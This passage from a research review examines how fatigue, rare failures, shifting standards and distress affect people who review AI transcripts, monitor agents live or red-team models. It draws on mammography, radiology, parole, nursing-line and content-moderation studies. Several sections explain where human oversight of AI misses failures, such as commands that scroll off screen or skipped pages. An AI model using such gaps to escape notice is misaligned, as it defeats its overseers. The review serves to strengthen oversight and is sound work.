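| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Readers became faster and recalled fewer women as they went along, but the researchers found no significant fall in the share of cancers detected. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the gap between the highest and lowest recall rates would amount to 28,400 recalls. When two readers saw the same women in opposite orders, both recalled fewer as they went along, so the decline wasn't simply due to easier cases coming later. It also appeared when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length, which means it wasn't merely a result of faster readers choosing longer sessions.

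According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, this fits a stricter criterion with no matching change in d′. Raising the criterion misses few additional cancers when nearly all the cases just above the old one are harmless. Early in a session, readers may recall many women whose images show only a faint oddity, few of whom have cancer, and later stop recalling such women.

The finding on missed cancers is less certain than the finding on recalls. For every five extra women examined, the estimated odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 women, that compounds to about 4% fewer cancers detected (from about 11% fewer to 2% more). Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast their result with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which found 5% fewer cancers detected and 19% fewer false recalls by about the 100th case. But the English and Norwegian estimates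 for cancer detection are close, so the studies may disagree less than this contrast suggests. Both are compatible with a small drop in detection, but neither supports a steep fall like the one on Mackworth's clock.

### Which other jobs look like reading transcripts

Mammograms differ from radar in ways that probably protect readers from a decline in detection over time. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, whereas a double jump of a clock hand lasts only an instant. By 1971 Broadbent had concluded from laboratory work that detections do not decline when signals stay in view. Mammogram readers also set their own pace and choose their own breaks.

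Evidence from other working environments is scarce. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in one medical database but knew of only four in real workplaces, including the Norwegian one. A 1944 report on radar operators found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes. A later study mixed simulated signals into live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 operators. At an airport, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and stop when they liked detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. However, performance fell over time when bags came quickly.

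Experts may also lose vigilance when their work gives them little to do. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) had professional air traffic controllers supervise simulated traffic for 45 minutes, with most of the work automated in one scenario. The brain signals that had tracked falling vigilance in students also tracked it in the controllers. But these signals only indirectly indicate how many problems a controller would miss.

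Reading finished transcripts is more like reading mammograms than monitoring radar, because the reviewer can scroll back or take a break. Watching an agent work live, ready to stop it if it does something dangerous, is closer to monitoring radar, because the warning sign may be a single command that scrolls off the screen within seconds. On this evidence, a testing team has more reason to worry about long shifts of live monitoring than about long sessions with saved transcripts, provided that transcript reviewers control their own pace.

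But the comparison with mammograms is limited because agent transcripts can take much longer to review. Half of the mammogram examinations took 36 seconds or less, and experts can sometimes sense within a quarter of a second that an image contains something abnormal. Nobody can take in a ten-hour agent run at a glance. A mammogram reader who speeds up may still look at the most suspicious areas first, but a transcript reader has to skip text without knowing what it contains. The same increase in speed could therefore cause transcript readers to miss more.

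### Two studies of people rating AI text

There is little direct evidence from people who judge AI output. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024), ten employees of a large technology company labelled real conversations between customers and a chatbot, using a spreadsheet for 25 minutes and a purpose-built labelling tool for another 25. They reported less mental effort with the tool but worked at about the same speed.

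Henley and Piorkowski remark in their conclusion that annotators begin to show signs of fatigue after an hour. They did not measure fatigue or check whether the labels became less accurate, and each person labelled for only 50 minutes of a session that lasted about 75. All ten annotators completed more labels in their second 25 minutes than in their first, whichever tool they used, presumably because they were still learning the task. The remark is reasonable, coming from people who were present at the sessions, but it can't justify a one-hour limit for safety reviewers.

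*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) followed raters for longer. Seven undergraduates each compared 60 pairs of short stories written by AI models and made six judgements about each pair. The researchers logged how long each pair took, partly to watch for fatigue, and found that the raters' pace stayed stable throughout. The slowest rater took a median of about seven minutes a pair and the fastest under two. Four raters reported no fatigue. Of the three who reported some, one said it would have changed their ratings and two said it might have.

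The raters could spread the work over seven days, so their steady pace across 60 pairs is weak evidence about what happens in one long sitting. Pace is also a poor measure of accuracy. The mammogram readers sped up without a clear rise in missed cancers, and a bored rater could keep to two minutes a pair while thinking less about each. The story-rating study could not have measured accuracy, because there is no agreed answer to whether a story is moving. The raters agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Neither study asked anyone to find a rare and dangerous failure, so a testing team that wants to know how long its reviewers stay accurate will have to plant failures and count how many they catch.

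### When failures become rare

The share of a reviewer's reports that are right also depends on prevalence, the share of cases that contain a real failure. If 10,000 transcripts have a prevalence of 10%, a reviewer with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 reports 900 of the 1,000 real failures along with 450 harmless transcripts, so 67% of the reports are right. If the developer then improves the model until only 0.1% of transcripts contain a failure, a reviewer with the same skill and threshold reports 9 of the 10 real failures and about 500 harmless transcripts, so fewer than 2% of the reports are right.

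Failures can be even rarer in real evaluations. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents found three in 141,006 test runs. A person who read all of those runs with a 5% false alarm rate would have raised about 7,000 false alarms.

Engineers who receive 500 false reports for every nine real ones may well ask the reviewer to be more selective. But if the reviewer's d′ stays at 2.93, the only way to get back to 67% correct reports at 0.1% prevalence is to raise the criterion until the hit rate falls to about 0.22. The reviewer would then send the engineers about three reports, two of them right, and miss eight of the ten failures. Breast screening programs accept a much lower proportion of correct reports, since only about one in five of the women recalled in the 2016 trial had cancer. A testing team could likewise decide that catching seven additional failures is worth about 42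 hours of work, spent taking a five-minute second look at each of 500 harmless transcripts.

People seem to raise their criterion when targets are rare, even if nobody asks them to. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms were both more frequent when targets were more common, so the people with the rarest targets were the least ready to report one. Participants' criteria also tended to become stricter over the session, more so when targets were rare, while d′ did not change.

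Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search, and his colleagues explain misses of rare targets with the multiple-decision model. In this model, a searcher examines one part of an image at a time, deciding whether it contains a target and whether to keep looking. As Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe the model, low prevalence makes people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target, but doesn't make them worse at telling targets from other things. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that time on task has a similar effect, which would explain why their readers became faster and more reluctant to recall women.

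If the model also applies to transcripts, the remaining failures will become harder to find as AI systems get safer. A reviewer who has read 300 harmless runs in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and may read only its first few pages and final answer. Clearer rules about what to report would not help reviewers catch a failure on a page they skipped. A team could check for this by planting failures at different points in transcripts and seeing whether reviewers miss more of those in the middle.

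Reviewers could also become stricter. People tend to widen a category as clear examples of it become rare, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer who once flagged only instructions for making weapons might see none for weeks and start to flag blunt remarks about politicians. False alarms would increase, and the team might not notice that its model had improved. If the old version produced 50 dangerous answers in 1,000, and the new one produces 10 dangerous answers and 40 blunt ones that reviewers now also flag, the reported failure rate is 5% for both.

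Whether the threshold rises or falls may depend on what reviewers learn about their own mistakes. They usually hear about their false alarms, because someone checks each report, but rarely about their misses, because nobody rechecks the transcripts they pass. A reviewer who hears only about false alarms has reason to become stricter about what counts as a failure, while one who gets no feedback has nothing to stop their idea of a failure from widening. English mammogram readers hear about both kinds of error, because their centres hold monthly reviews of cancers found between screenings. This may partly explain why their stricter criterion reduced detections so little, although the trial did not test that explanation.

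AI reviewers could get similar feedback if their team told them which planted failures they had missed. But planting many failures also makes failures more common, so reviewers may catch a larger share of them in a queue with one planted failure in 20 than in the ordinary queue. To check whether reviewers have started counting more kinds of answers as failures, the team could slip in transcripts that the same reviewers judged months earlier. If they now flag answers they used to pass, their standard has changed, even if the model has changed too.

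## Long days, lost sleep and many decisions in a row

A team that keeps the same few people labelling for weeks needs to know whether tiredness builds up from one session to the next. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students trained on 65 tweets and then labelled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May, while the software recorded the time of every label.

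Agreement among the three annotators fell from a κ of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of κ sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, here one in five, so any two annotators gave the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the seventh. More than half of the fall came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). Over the whole campaign κ was 0.76, which is excellent by the usual convention, so reporting only the overall figure would have hidden the decline.

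Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for signs that the students had stopped thinking about each tweet, including longer runs of the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, mainly because of two of the three students. The researchers call this autopilot, but a student who still read every tweet would also produce longer runs after starting to call more of them neutral. If an annotator judges every tweet separately, the chance that the next label matches the last is the sum of the squared shares of each label, Σp², and the average run is about 1/(1 − Σp²). With 40% neutral, 40% negative and 20% positive labels, the average run is 1.56. With 60% neutral, 25% negative and 15% positive, it is 1.80.

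Speed was a poor warning sign. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the biggest drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about. Practice alone can make people faster. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelling attempts at social influence also sped up, and their agreement barely changed (from 0.319 to 0.327 on a measure similar to κ).

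### Were the early labels independent?

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy and read borderline cases in similar ways. They also say that the students worked independently and could not see one another's labels. But for a quarter of the tweets, all three students labeled the same tweet within a minute. At 10 to 20 seconds a tweet, they must have been within a few tweets of each other in the queue. They were probably working at the same sitting, perhaps in the same room, where the software could not have stopped them from talking.

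Another reason for doubt is that, in the table, agreement drops from 0.98 to 0.80 once the gap exceeds a minute and then stays the same for gaps of up to a day. A person's energy is unlikely to change much in five minutes and then hold steady until evening, and so is their idea of a negative tweet. Conversation between the students would produce a sudden drop like this, but the 1-to-60-minute group has only 120 tweets and nobody has shown that the students conferred.

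If the students did confer, some of the decline came from their starting to work alone. Based on the table's figures, κ would be near 0.98 for a batch in which they labelled every item within a minute of each other, and near 0.65 for one in which they labelled every item more than a day apart. The average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh, so the change in timing could account for most of the fall. The true level of independent agreement might have been around 0.65 throughout. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend shared live sessions to raise κ towards 0.98, but if talking produced the 0.98, those sessions would raise agreement without improving the labels.

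Tiredness or exams could still have contributed. The first three batches fell in ordinary lecture weeks, the fifth coincided with end-of-quarter deadlines, and two students finished the seventh the day before the university's pause in non-academic activities. Exams might have made the students sleep less, hurry, or spread their labelling over more days. Because batch number, time gaps and exam pressure all rose together, it's impossible to tell from the data which one made the labelling worse.

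The students' standards might also have drifted apart. Pairs of students disagreed 1,448 times about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and the next most common kind of disagreement occurred 420 times. A student who gradually decided that ironic complaints were neutral could agree less with the others while staying alert and consistent. In their results, Abdulmumin and colleagues report that confusion between negative and neutral grew in later batches, which would suggest drift. But in their discussion they call that confusion stable and attribute the decline in agreement to more confusion between labels of every kind, which would suggest carelessness.

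The study makes some other explanations unlikely. Agreement hardly varied with tweet length, so the late batches probably weren't just harder. The same three people also labelled every batch, which matters because a change of annotators can look like a loss of quality. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), where annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise, agreement ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, mostly because different people had labelled them.

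A team can separate drift from tiredness if it shuffles the cases and secretly repeats some of them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical contrasts in research papers, did both. One of its two annotators marked 5.6% of recent examples as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, labelled on a different day, but the rate stayed flat within each batch. Tiredness that builds during a session would have changed the rate within a batch, so this annotator had more likely come back with a different standard. The two annotators gave 61 and 67 of the 80 hidden repeats the same label as before, which shows how much people's labels vary even without a trend.

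### How tired attackers get

All of these people were labelling text. The closest evidence on people who attack systems comes from the US National Security Agency. Dykstra and Paul (2018), in *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)*, surveyed 126 operators at four of the agency's sites. The operators carried out "tactical cyber operations", a category that includes penetration testing, which means breaking into an organisation's systems to test its defences. They rated their tiredness and frustration on 20-point scales just before and after an operation, and completed 361 surveys in all. Operations lasted about five hours on average.

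In *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, Paul and Dykstra report that tiredness and frustration rose during operations by 16% and 12% of the full rating scale. The average tiredness rating went from 6.19 to 9.47, an increase of about half, but was still close to the label in the middle of the scale, "A little tired, less than fresh". Tiredness tended to rise more in longer operations (a correlation of 0.36), and Paul and Dykstra report that tiredness and frustration start to compound after five hours.

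The operators did not think their work had suffered. They rated their own performance at 14.2 out of 20 on average, and the rating had almost no correlation with the length of the operation (0.03) or the rise in tiredness (−0.08). Dykstra and Paul suspect that working where failure is not an option affected these answers. Even operators who know whether they reached the target also can't count the openings they never noticed. An AI team could ask its testers the same two questions before and after each session and compare the answers with the number of distinct weaknesses the testers found.

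### Long shifts and lost sleep

Radiology offers better evidence about accuracy, because researchers can use images with a known answer. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes an experiment in which 40 radiologists and trainees judged the same 60 bone images, half of them with fractures, once before any clinical work and once after a day of it. Their accuracy was at least 4% lower after the day's work, and harder cases can't explain the difference because the images were the same. Eye tracking on some of the images showed that late in the day people looked for longer and took longer to land on a fracture, so taking more time evidently did not make up for being tired. The mammogram readers in England, by contrast, had sped up.

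*Error and discrepancy in radiology* adds that the trainees' detection of fractures fell more than the senior radiologists' did. It also mentions research from the 1970s and 1980s, in which some studies found that radiologists detected fewer lung nodules at the end of the day and others found no change.

The largest study of shift length is *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018), which covers 2,922,377 examinations that a company's radiologists read remotely in their ordinary work. Later checks found a major error in 4,294 of them, or 0.15%. Errors were more common late in a shift and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. Shifts with an error also had more examinations, 119 on average compared with 68 for all shifts.

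The figure for busy shifts is close to what chance would produce, so it does not show that volume causes errors. If every examination carries the same small risk of error, a shift with twice as many examinations is about twice as likely to contain one. Shifts with errors should then average the overall mean plus the variance divided by that mean. With a mean of 67.6 examinations and a standard deviation of 60.24, that gives about 121, almost the 119 that Hanna and colleagues observed. The radiologists may have been just as accurate on busy shifts as on quiet ones.

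The hourly pattern is harder to explain away, since shifts that end after eight hours add nothing to the count at hour ten. But the count still depends on how many examinations radiologists read each hour. The tenth hour of a shift that starts in the evening also falls near dawn, so the peak may reflect lack of sleep and the low point of the body clock as well as long hours.

*Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which major errors occurred in 0.13% of daytime X-rays, ultrasounds and CT scans and 0.14% of overnight ones, a difference of one error per 10,000 exams. For MRI and scans of blood vessels, the rate rose from 0.15% by day to 0.23% overnight. Both differences are small in absolute terms, but the second is an increase of about half. An AI team whose reviewers miss far more than radiologists do would notice a proportional increase of that size.

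Rest may reduce the effect of night work. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior doctors corrected junior doctors' emergency reports no more often at night than by day. The hospital required 24 hours of rest before a night shift. But the juniors also wrote about 20 reports an hour at night, compared with 26 by day, so the lighter load may have helped as much as the rest.

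Evidence from outside radiology is similar. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites a review across several industries in which injuries and accidents were 1.3 times as likely on night shifts, and 1.81 times as likely on hospital night shifts, with the risk growing as shifts got longer. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that in experiments, sleep deprivation has affected some mental tasks as much as being drunk. *Effects of night-float shifts on cognitive function among radiology residents* links traditional medical shifts of 24 to 36 hours to changes in mood, thinking and coordination. Accident records come from real work, but they can also reflect thin staffing or poor lighting at night. Laboratory tests of sleepy people avoid that problem, though their tasks can be unlike real work. Because these two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses and mostly agree, the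 case against tired overnight reviewing is fairly strong, although neither measures how many more failures a sleepy reviewer would miss in a transcript.

### The parole judges

The contractor in the earlier example had judged 180 transcripts by Thursday evening. Long hours might explain the missed failure, but so might making 180 decisions. Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions in a row changes or worsens the later ones. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* traces the idea to Baumeister's strength model of self-control, in which willpower is limited and each decision uses some of it up. Psychologists call the drained state ego depletion.

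The most famous evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings. Eight experienced judges made these rulings over 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *How Extraneous Factors Impact Judicial Decisionmaking* (2011). Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The rate of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to almost zero during a session, then returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that tired judges fell back on the easy option of refusing the request and leaving things as they were.

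That reading depends on each session's cases arriving in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not say whether the decline was still as large.

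Glöckner then tested whether a judge who never gets tired could produce the same curve. Favourable rulings took an average of 7.4 minutes and unfavourable ones 5.2. He simulated a judge who avoids starting a case that looks too long to finish before lunch. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. If 36% of all cases deserve a favourable ruling, only about 13% of the cases that still fit deserve one. The judge puts off the longer case until after lunch, so the next session is more likely to open with a favourable ruling. Simulating many such sessions produced a decline in favourable rulings similar in shape and size to the real one.

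The simulation assumes that the judge can guess roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that the judges did not know its details in advance, though the thickness of a file or the presence of a lawyer might have given them a clue. Glöckner also found a milder problem that doesn't depend on such guesses. Danziger and colleagues had dropped the last 5% of rulings in each session, and long cases are more likely to run over the time limit and so come last. If rulings also tend to resemble the one before, dropping the last few is enough to create a downward slope. Tiredness may still have affected the real judges, but the curve can't be used to estimate how much.

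The effect is suspiciously large. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a standardised difference (d) of 1.96, which means a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other about 92% of the time. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues that no psychological mechanism could have such a large effect and that psychologists should stop teaching the finding. Calling it impossible may be too confident, but an effect that large is a good reason to look for an artefact, and Glöckner found a plausible one.

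Glöckner reports that 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants repeated an experiment on ego depletion, the idea that willpower is a store that runs down with use. They found a d of 0.04, not significantly different from zero. With an effect that small, a random person from the depleted group would do worse than a random person from the control group about 51% of the time. Glöckner acknowledges that real work might drain people more than a short laboratory task does. If so, researchers should be able to find the effect in real work.

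*Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) criticizes writers on AI in law for citing the parole study's hungry-judge effect to argue for automated decision aids, even though the effect is doubtful. Anyone who wants to replace human safety reviewers because of decision fatigue would be making the same mistake.

### Nurses on the telephone

Decision fatigue could exist even if willpower is not a store that runs down. Thinking hard might feel harder as the day goes on, so people gather less information and rely more on habit. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tested this version on a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care, from "wait" to "immediately".

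Andersson and colleagues argue that earlier researchers had too much freedom in what to count as fatigue. Researchers have blamed fatigue both when doctors prescribed more antibiotics later in the day and when surgeons recommended fewer operations. Persson, who co-wrote the nurse study, had previously estimated that the share of patients scheduled for surgery at one clinic fell from about 40% to 20% over a half-day. A theory is hard to refute if doing more and doing less can both confirm it. The same problem would arise in AI testing, where passing a transcript saves work and flagging it feels safe, so someone who believes in decision fatigue could use it to explain a rise in either. Andersson and colleagues therefore fixed their predictions and methods before they had access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and would more often choose the rating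 they usually gave for that kind of complaint.

The full dataset had 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but the most informative comparison used up to 9,648 calls taken in the afternoon, when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for about six and a half hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups took callers from the same queue in an essentially random order. The two groups rated callers almost alike. The morning nurses' ratings were slightly higher (d = 0.05, 95% interval −0.002 to 0.102), and their odds of choosing their usual rating were 1.07 times as high (0.94 to 1.20). In a second comparison, of calls just before and just after a break, both differences were small and opposite to what decision fatigue would produce.

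Andersson and colleagues conclude that the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, depends on how large an effect the researchers allowed for. They described the possible effects with a bell curve that had a standard deviation of 10, although the rating scale was only four points long. Most of the effects they allowed for were therefore impossible, and a small real effect would have looked like no effect. A rough recalculation with a standard deviation of 0.2 points changes the result for the urgency ratings in the overlapping shifts from 22 to 1 against an effect to about 2 to 1 in favour. The other three tests would still favour no effect, but less strongly.

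The intervals rule out anything like the parole effect, but not a modest return to habit. If fresh nurses chose their usual rating half of the time, tired ones could have chosen it up to about 54.5% of the time. The study also had no correct ratings to compare against, so it could have missed a loss of accuracy if tired nurses overrated some callers and underrated others, leaving the average unchanged. The nurses used a decision support system, which may have kept their ratings steady.

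A researcher could also easily mistake a change in the nurses' callers for decision fatigue. The nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at about eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. The rise may come from the callers, since people who ring at midnight probably have more urgent problems and their local clinic is closed. A testing team that sends its strangest transcripts to the night shift could likewise blame fatigue for differences in reviewers' ratings that come from the transcripts.

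Some evidence for decision fatigue comes from other fields. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles. One of them, a study of 605,835 forecasts of company earnings, found that analysts who issued many forecasts in a day became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb. Unlike urgency ratings, forecasts have a right answer. But analysts may leave the hardest companies, or the ones they care least about, until last, which would make their later forecasts less accurate even without fatigue.

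The mammogram readers became stricter as they read more cases, but changing expectations, rather than depleted willpower, could explain that. The nurses' results don't contradict the readers' results, since a nurse took only about 21 calls in a typical shift, each from a different person with a different complaint. Current evidence gives a testing company better grounds for limiting night work and very long shifts than for limiting the number of verdicts a reviewer gives in a day.

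A company whose reviewers work overlapping shifts could repeat the nurse study using planted failures, so that the correct verdicts are known. It could assign the same failures at random to reviewers starting and finishing work, and ask them how long they had slept. To separate the effect of tiredness from that of the number of decisions, it could vary the number of transcripts per shift while keeping the hours the same. If fresh reviewers caught 90% of the planted failures and tired ones caught 75%, about 100 verdicts on planted failures from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If tired reviewers caught 85%, detecting the difference would take nearly 700 from each group.

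## Mood, distress and exposure to harmful material

Sleep usually cures tiredness, but some testers sleep badly because of what they have read or written at work. The seriousness of such effects depends partly on how long they last. A bad mood may pass by evening. Distress, in the clinical sense, can last for weeks or longer and may include anxiety, nightmares and intrusive thoughts (unwanted memories or images that keep coming back). Burnout builds up over months of strain at work and leaves people exhausted, detached from the job and doubtful that they are any good at it.

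Researchers measure mood and distress with different questionnaires. The PANAS (Positive and Negative Affect Schedule) has people rate how strongly they feel a list of emotions, often at that moment. The CORE-10 asks ten questions about the past week, on subjects such as anxiety, depression and trauma. A reviewer could therefore truthfully report a good mood during a session on the PANAS and high distress over the past week on the CORE-10.

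### Why playing an attacker may be worse than watching

Red-teamers, unlike content moderators, may have to think like an abuser. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this puts them at extra risk. It uses the term "interactional labour" for the cycle of playing an attacker, documenting what the model produced and starting again.

The argument that taking part can do more damage than watching is based on studies of people who have done real harm. Several studies found more symptoms of post-traumatic stress in American veterans who had killed someone than in other veterans, even after allowing for how much violence they had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety. The proposed reason is shame, since people who act against their own morals may come to think worse of themselves.

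To support these comparisons, Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants had to give electric shocks to a computer-generated learner whenever she got a memory question wrong. Like red-teamers, they knew they weren't hurting a real person, but their bodies and behaviour still showed stress. The reaction was weaker when the learner communicated only by text, which is how most testers deal with a chatbot.

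Stress during a session also differs from nightmares a month later. Actors are a closer comparison for lasting effects because, like red-teamers, they are only pretending. Some who played depressed or dying patients for medical trainees began to notice similar symptoms in their own lives. Red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance (constantly watching for danger). These accounts come from interviews and newspaper articles, so they establish that some testers suffer but not how many.

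Pendse and colleagues then looked for safeguards in four professions that share some part of the work.

| Profession | Strain it shares with red teaming | What people in it do | Version for red teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | A role can blur into the self | Step out of the role afterwards and talk about it | A separate username or chat app for attacks, then a group debrief |
| Therapists | Endless similar cases wear down compassion | Keep a varied caseload | A mix of projects for each tester |
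| Conflict photographers | They record suffering in detail | Treat exposure like a dose of radiation and watch for personal warning signs | Cut exposure when sleep, drinking or morale changes |
| Content moderators | The material never stops | Talk to colleagues, shrink images, mute sound | Paid peer supporters, confidential help, news of what their findings changed |

Pendse and colleagues argue by analogy. They report no trial showing that a second username helps red-teamers sleep, and no data on accuracy. They suggest that healthier testers would find more faults, because traumatised journalists can get stuck on a narrow part of a story and because research links lasting, uncontrollable stress to lower creativity. They leave testing this in red teams to future studies.

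In earlier interviews, the better people were at red teaming, the worse they felt about themselves. Success may cause the distress, since skilled testers get the model to produce more of the worst material. A vivid imagination might also make someone both better at the job and easier to upset. In either case, a company that compared its testers could find that the most distressed ones had the most findings, even if each of them would have found more in better health.

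### How many moderators are distressed

In *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed 188 content moderators using the CORE-10. They found that 34.6% were in the moderate-to-severe range, 53.0% exceeded the cut-off for clinical distress, and 6.9% were in the healthy range. Pendse and colleagues write that 93.1% of these moderators had moderate to severe distress, but that figure seems to be everyone outside the healthy range, including the roughly 40% who had some symptoms but fell below the clinical cut-off.

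The lower figure is still alarming, but it may not hold for moderators in general. Spence and colleagues recruited through professional networks and social media, and asked people to pass the survey on to coworkers. Moderators who had been hurt by the job might have been more likely to respond.

In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed moderators at a single international company to see whether the results of the first survey would hold up. Of about 200 moderators, 160 took part, and 24.4% of those scored in the moderate-to-severe range. The share among all the company's moderators could be anywhere from about 20%, if none of the 40 or so who didn't take part were in that range, to about 40%, if all of them were. Self-selection may not be the only reason the rate was lower than in the first survey, because the two groups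 also differed in age, sex and region.

In both surveys, people who saw distressing material every day reported more distress. At the company, they scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point CORE-10 than people who saw it weekly or monthly. But those who saw it weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less often. If that pattern is real, rotating the worst material so that nobody sees it daily might prevent much of the harm.

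Causes are harder to establish, because an anxious moderator may find more posts distressing, and a distressed one may find colleagues less supportive. In the first survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. This fits the advice of Pendse and colleagues on peer support and feedback, but it can't prove either works. Moderation can also compare well with other jobs. Half of the 89 people at the company who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

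Counselling had mixed results. Moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but not significantly less general distress. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek help, which would hide some of the services' benefit. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, which supports the earlier concern that testers on insecure contracts may be afraid to use such services.

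A third of the company's moderators said that the wellbeing services made them more productive, but neither survey measured accuracy or burnout. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) notes that only a few recent studies have tried to measure reviewers' wellbeing, and that researchers disagree about what to measure. According to Spence and colleagues, employers can expect moderators to classify over 95% of content correctly, so some employers presumably keep accuracy records that researchers could compare with distress scores.

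### The red-teamers who enjoyed it

Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), and they made 38,961 attempts to get language models to say something harmful. The researchers warned them about the content and encouraged them to choose topics within their own tolerance. In surveys and informal comments, the crowdworkers reported that they enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions.

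Workers from one of the two hiring platforms then reviewed 1,000 of the attacks. They could preview a conversation and skip it, and could talk to one another and the researchers in a group chat. After ten tasks they received an optional survey that asked how often they had felt various positive and negative emotions. Respondents generally reported little negative emotion and more positive emotion.

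Such answers can easily leave out the people who disliked the work most. About 50 testers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, more than 600 each, while everyone else wrote about 30 each. Someone who hated the task could stop after one set of five conversations. The reviewers' survey has the same problem, because it reached only those who completed ten tasks. Suppose 100 reviewers start and 40 find the work upsetting. If 30 of those 40 leave before the tenth task, only 10 of the remaining 70 are upset, so the survey would find 14% instead of 40%.

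The work was also milder than some of what Pendse and colleagues describe. Testers chose their own topics, exchanged text with models from 2022, and usually stopped within four turns. A full-time tester whose employer assigns them violent images could have a very different experience, so the two accounts don't contradict each other.

Some testers were much better at the job than others. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether these differences had distorted their comparison of models, using an analysis that accounted for each tester, the hiring platform and how harmful the attack's stated aim was. The analysis did not include mood, so it can't show whether the testers who enjoyed themselves most were also the most effective.

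A small effect of mood would have been hard to detect anyway, because people disagreed about which attacks had worked. When the attacker and three reviewers rated success on a five-point scale, their agreement (κ) was 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's own rating raised it further to 0.55. If about 35% of attacks count as successes, as the attackers' ratings suggest, a κ of 0.55 means two reviewers disagree about roughly one attack in five.

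### Experiments that measured both feelings and accuracy

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, changed how material looked to content moderators during live review work. They measured review quality and handling time, and used the PANAS to track emotions. Turning the material grey was easy and could significantly change its emotional impact, but fully blurring it made the job difficult.

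In other experiments on blurring, when researchers set the blur level, moderators became less accurate as it increased. Letting moderators control the blur themselves reduced the work's emotional impact on them without reducing their accuracy or speed.

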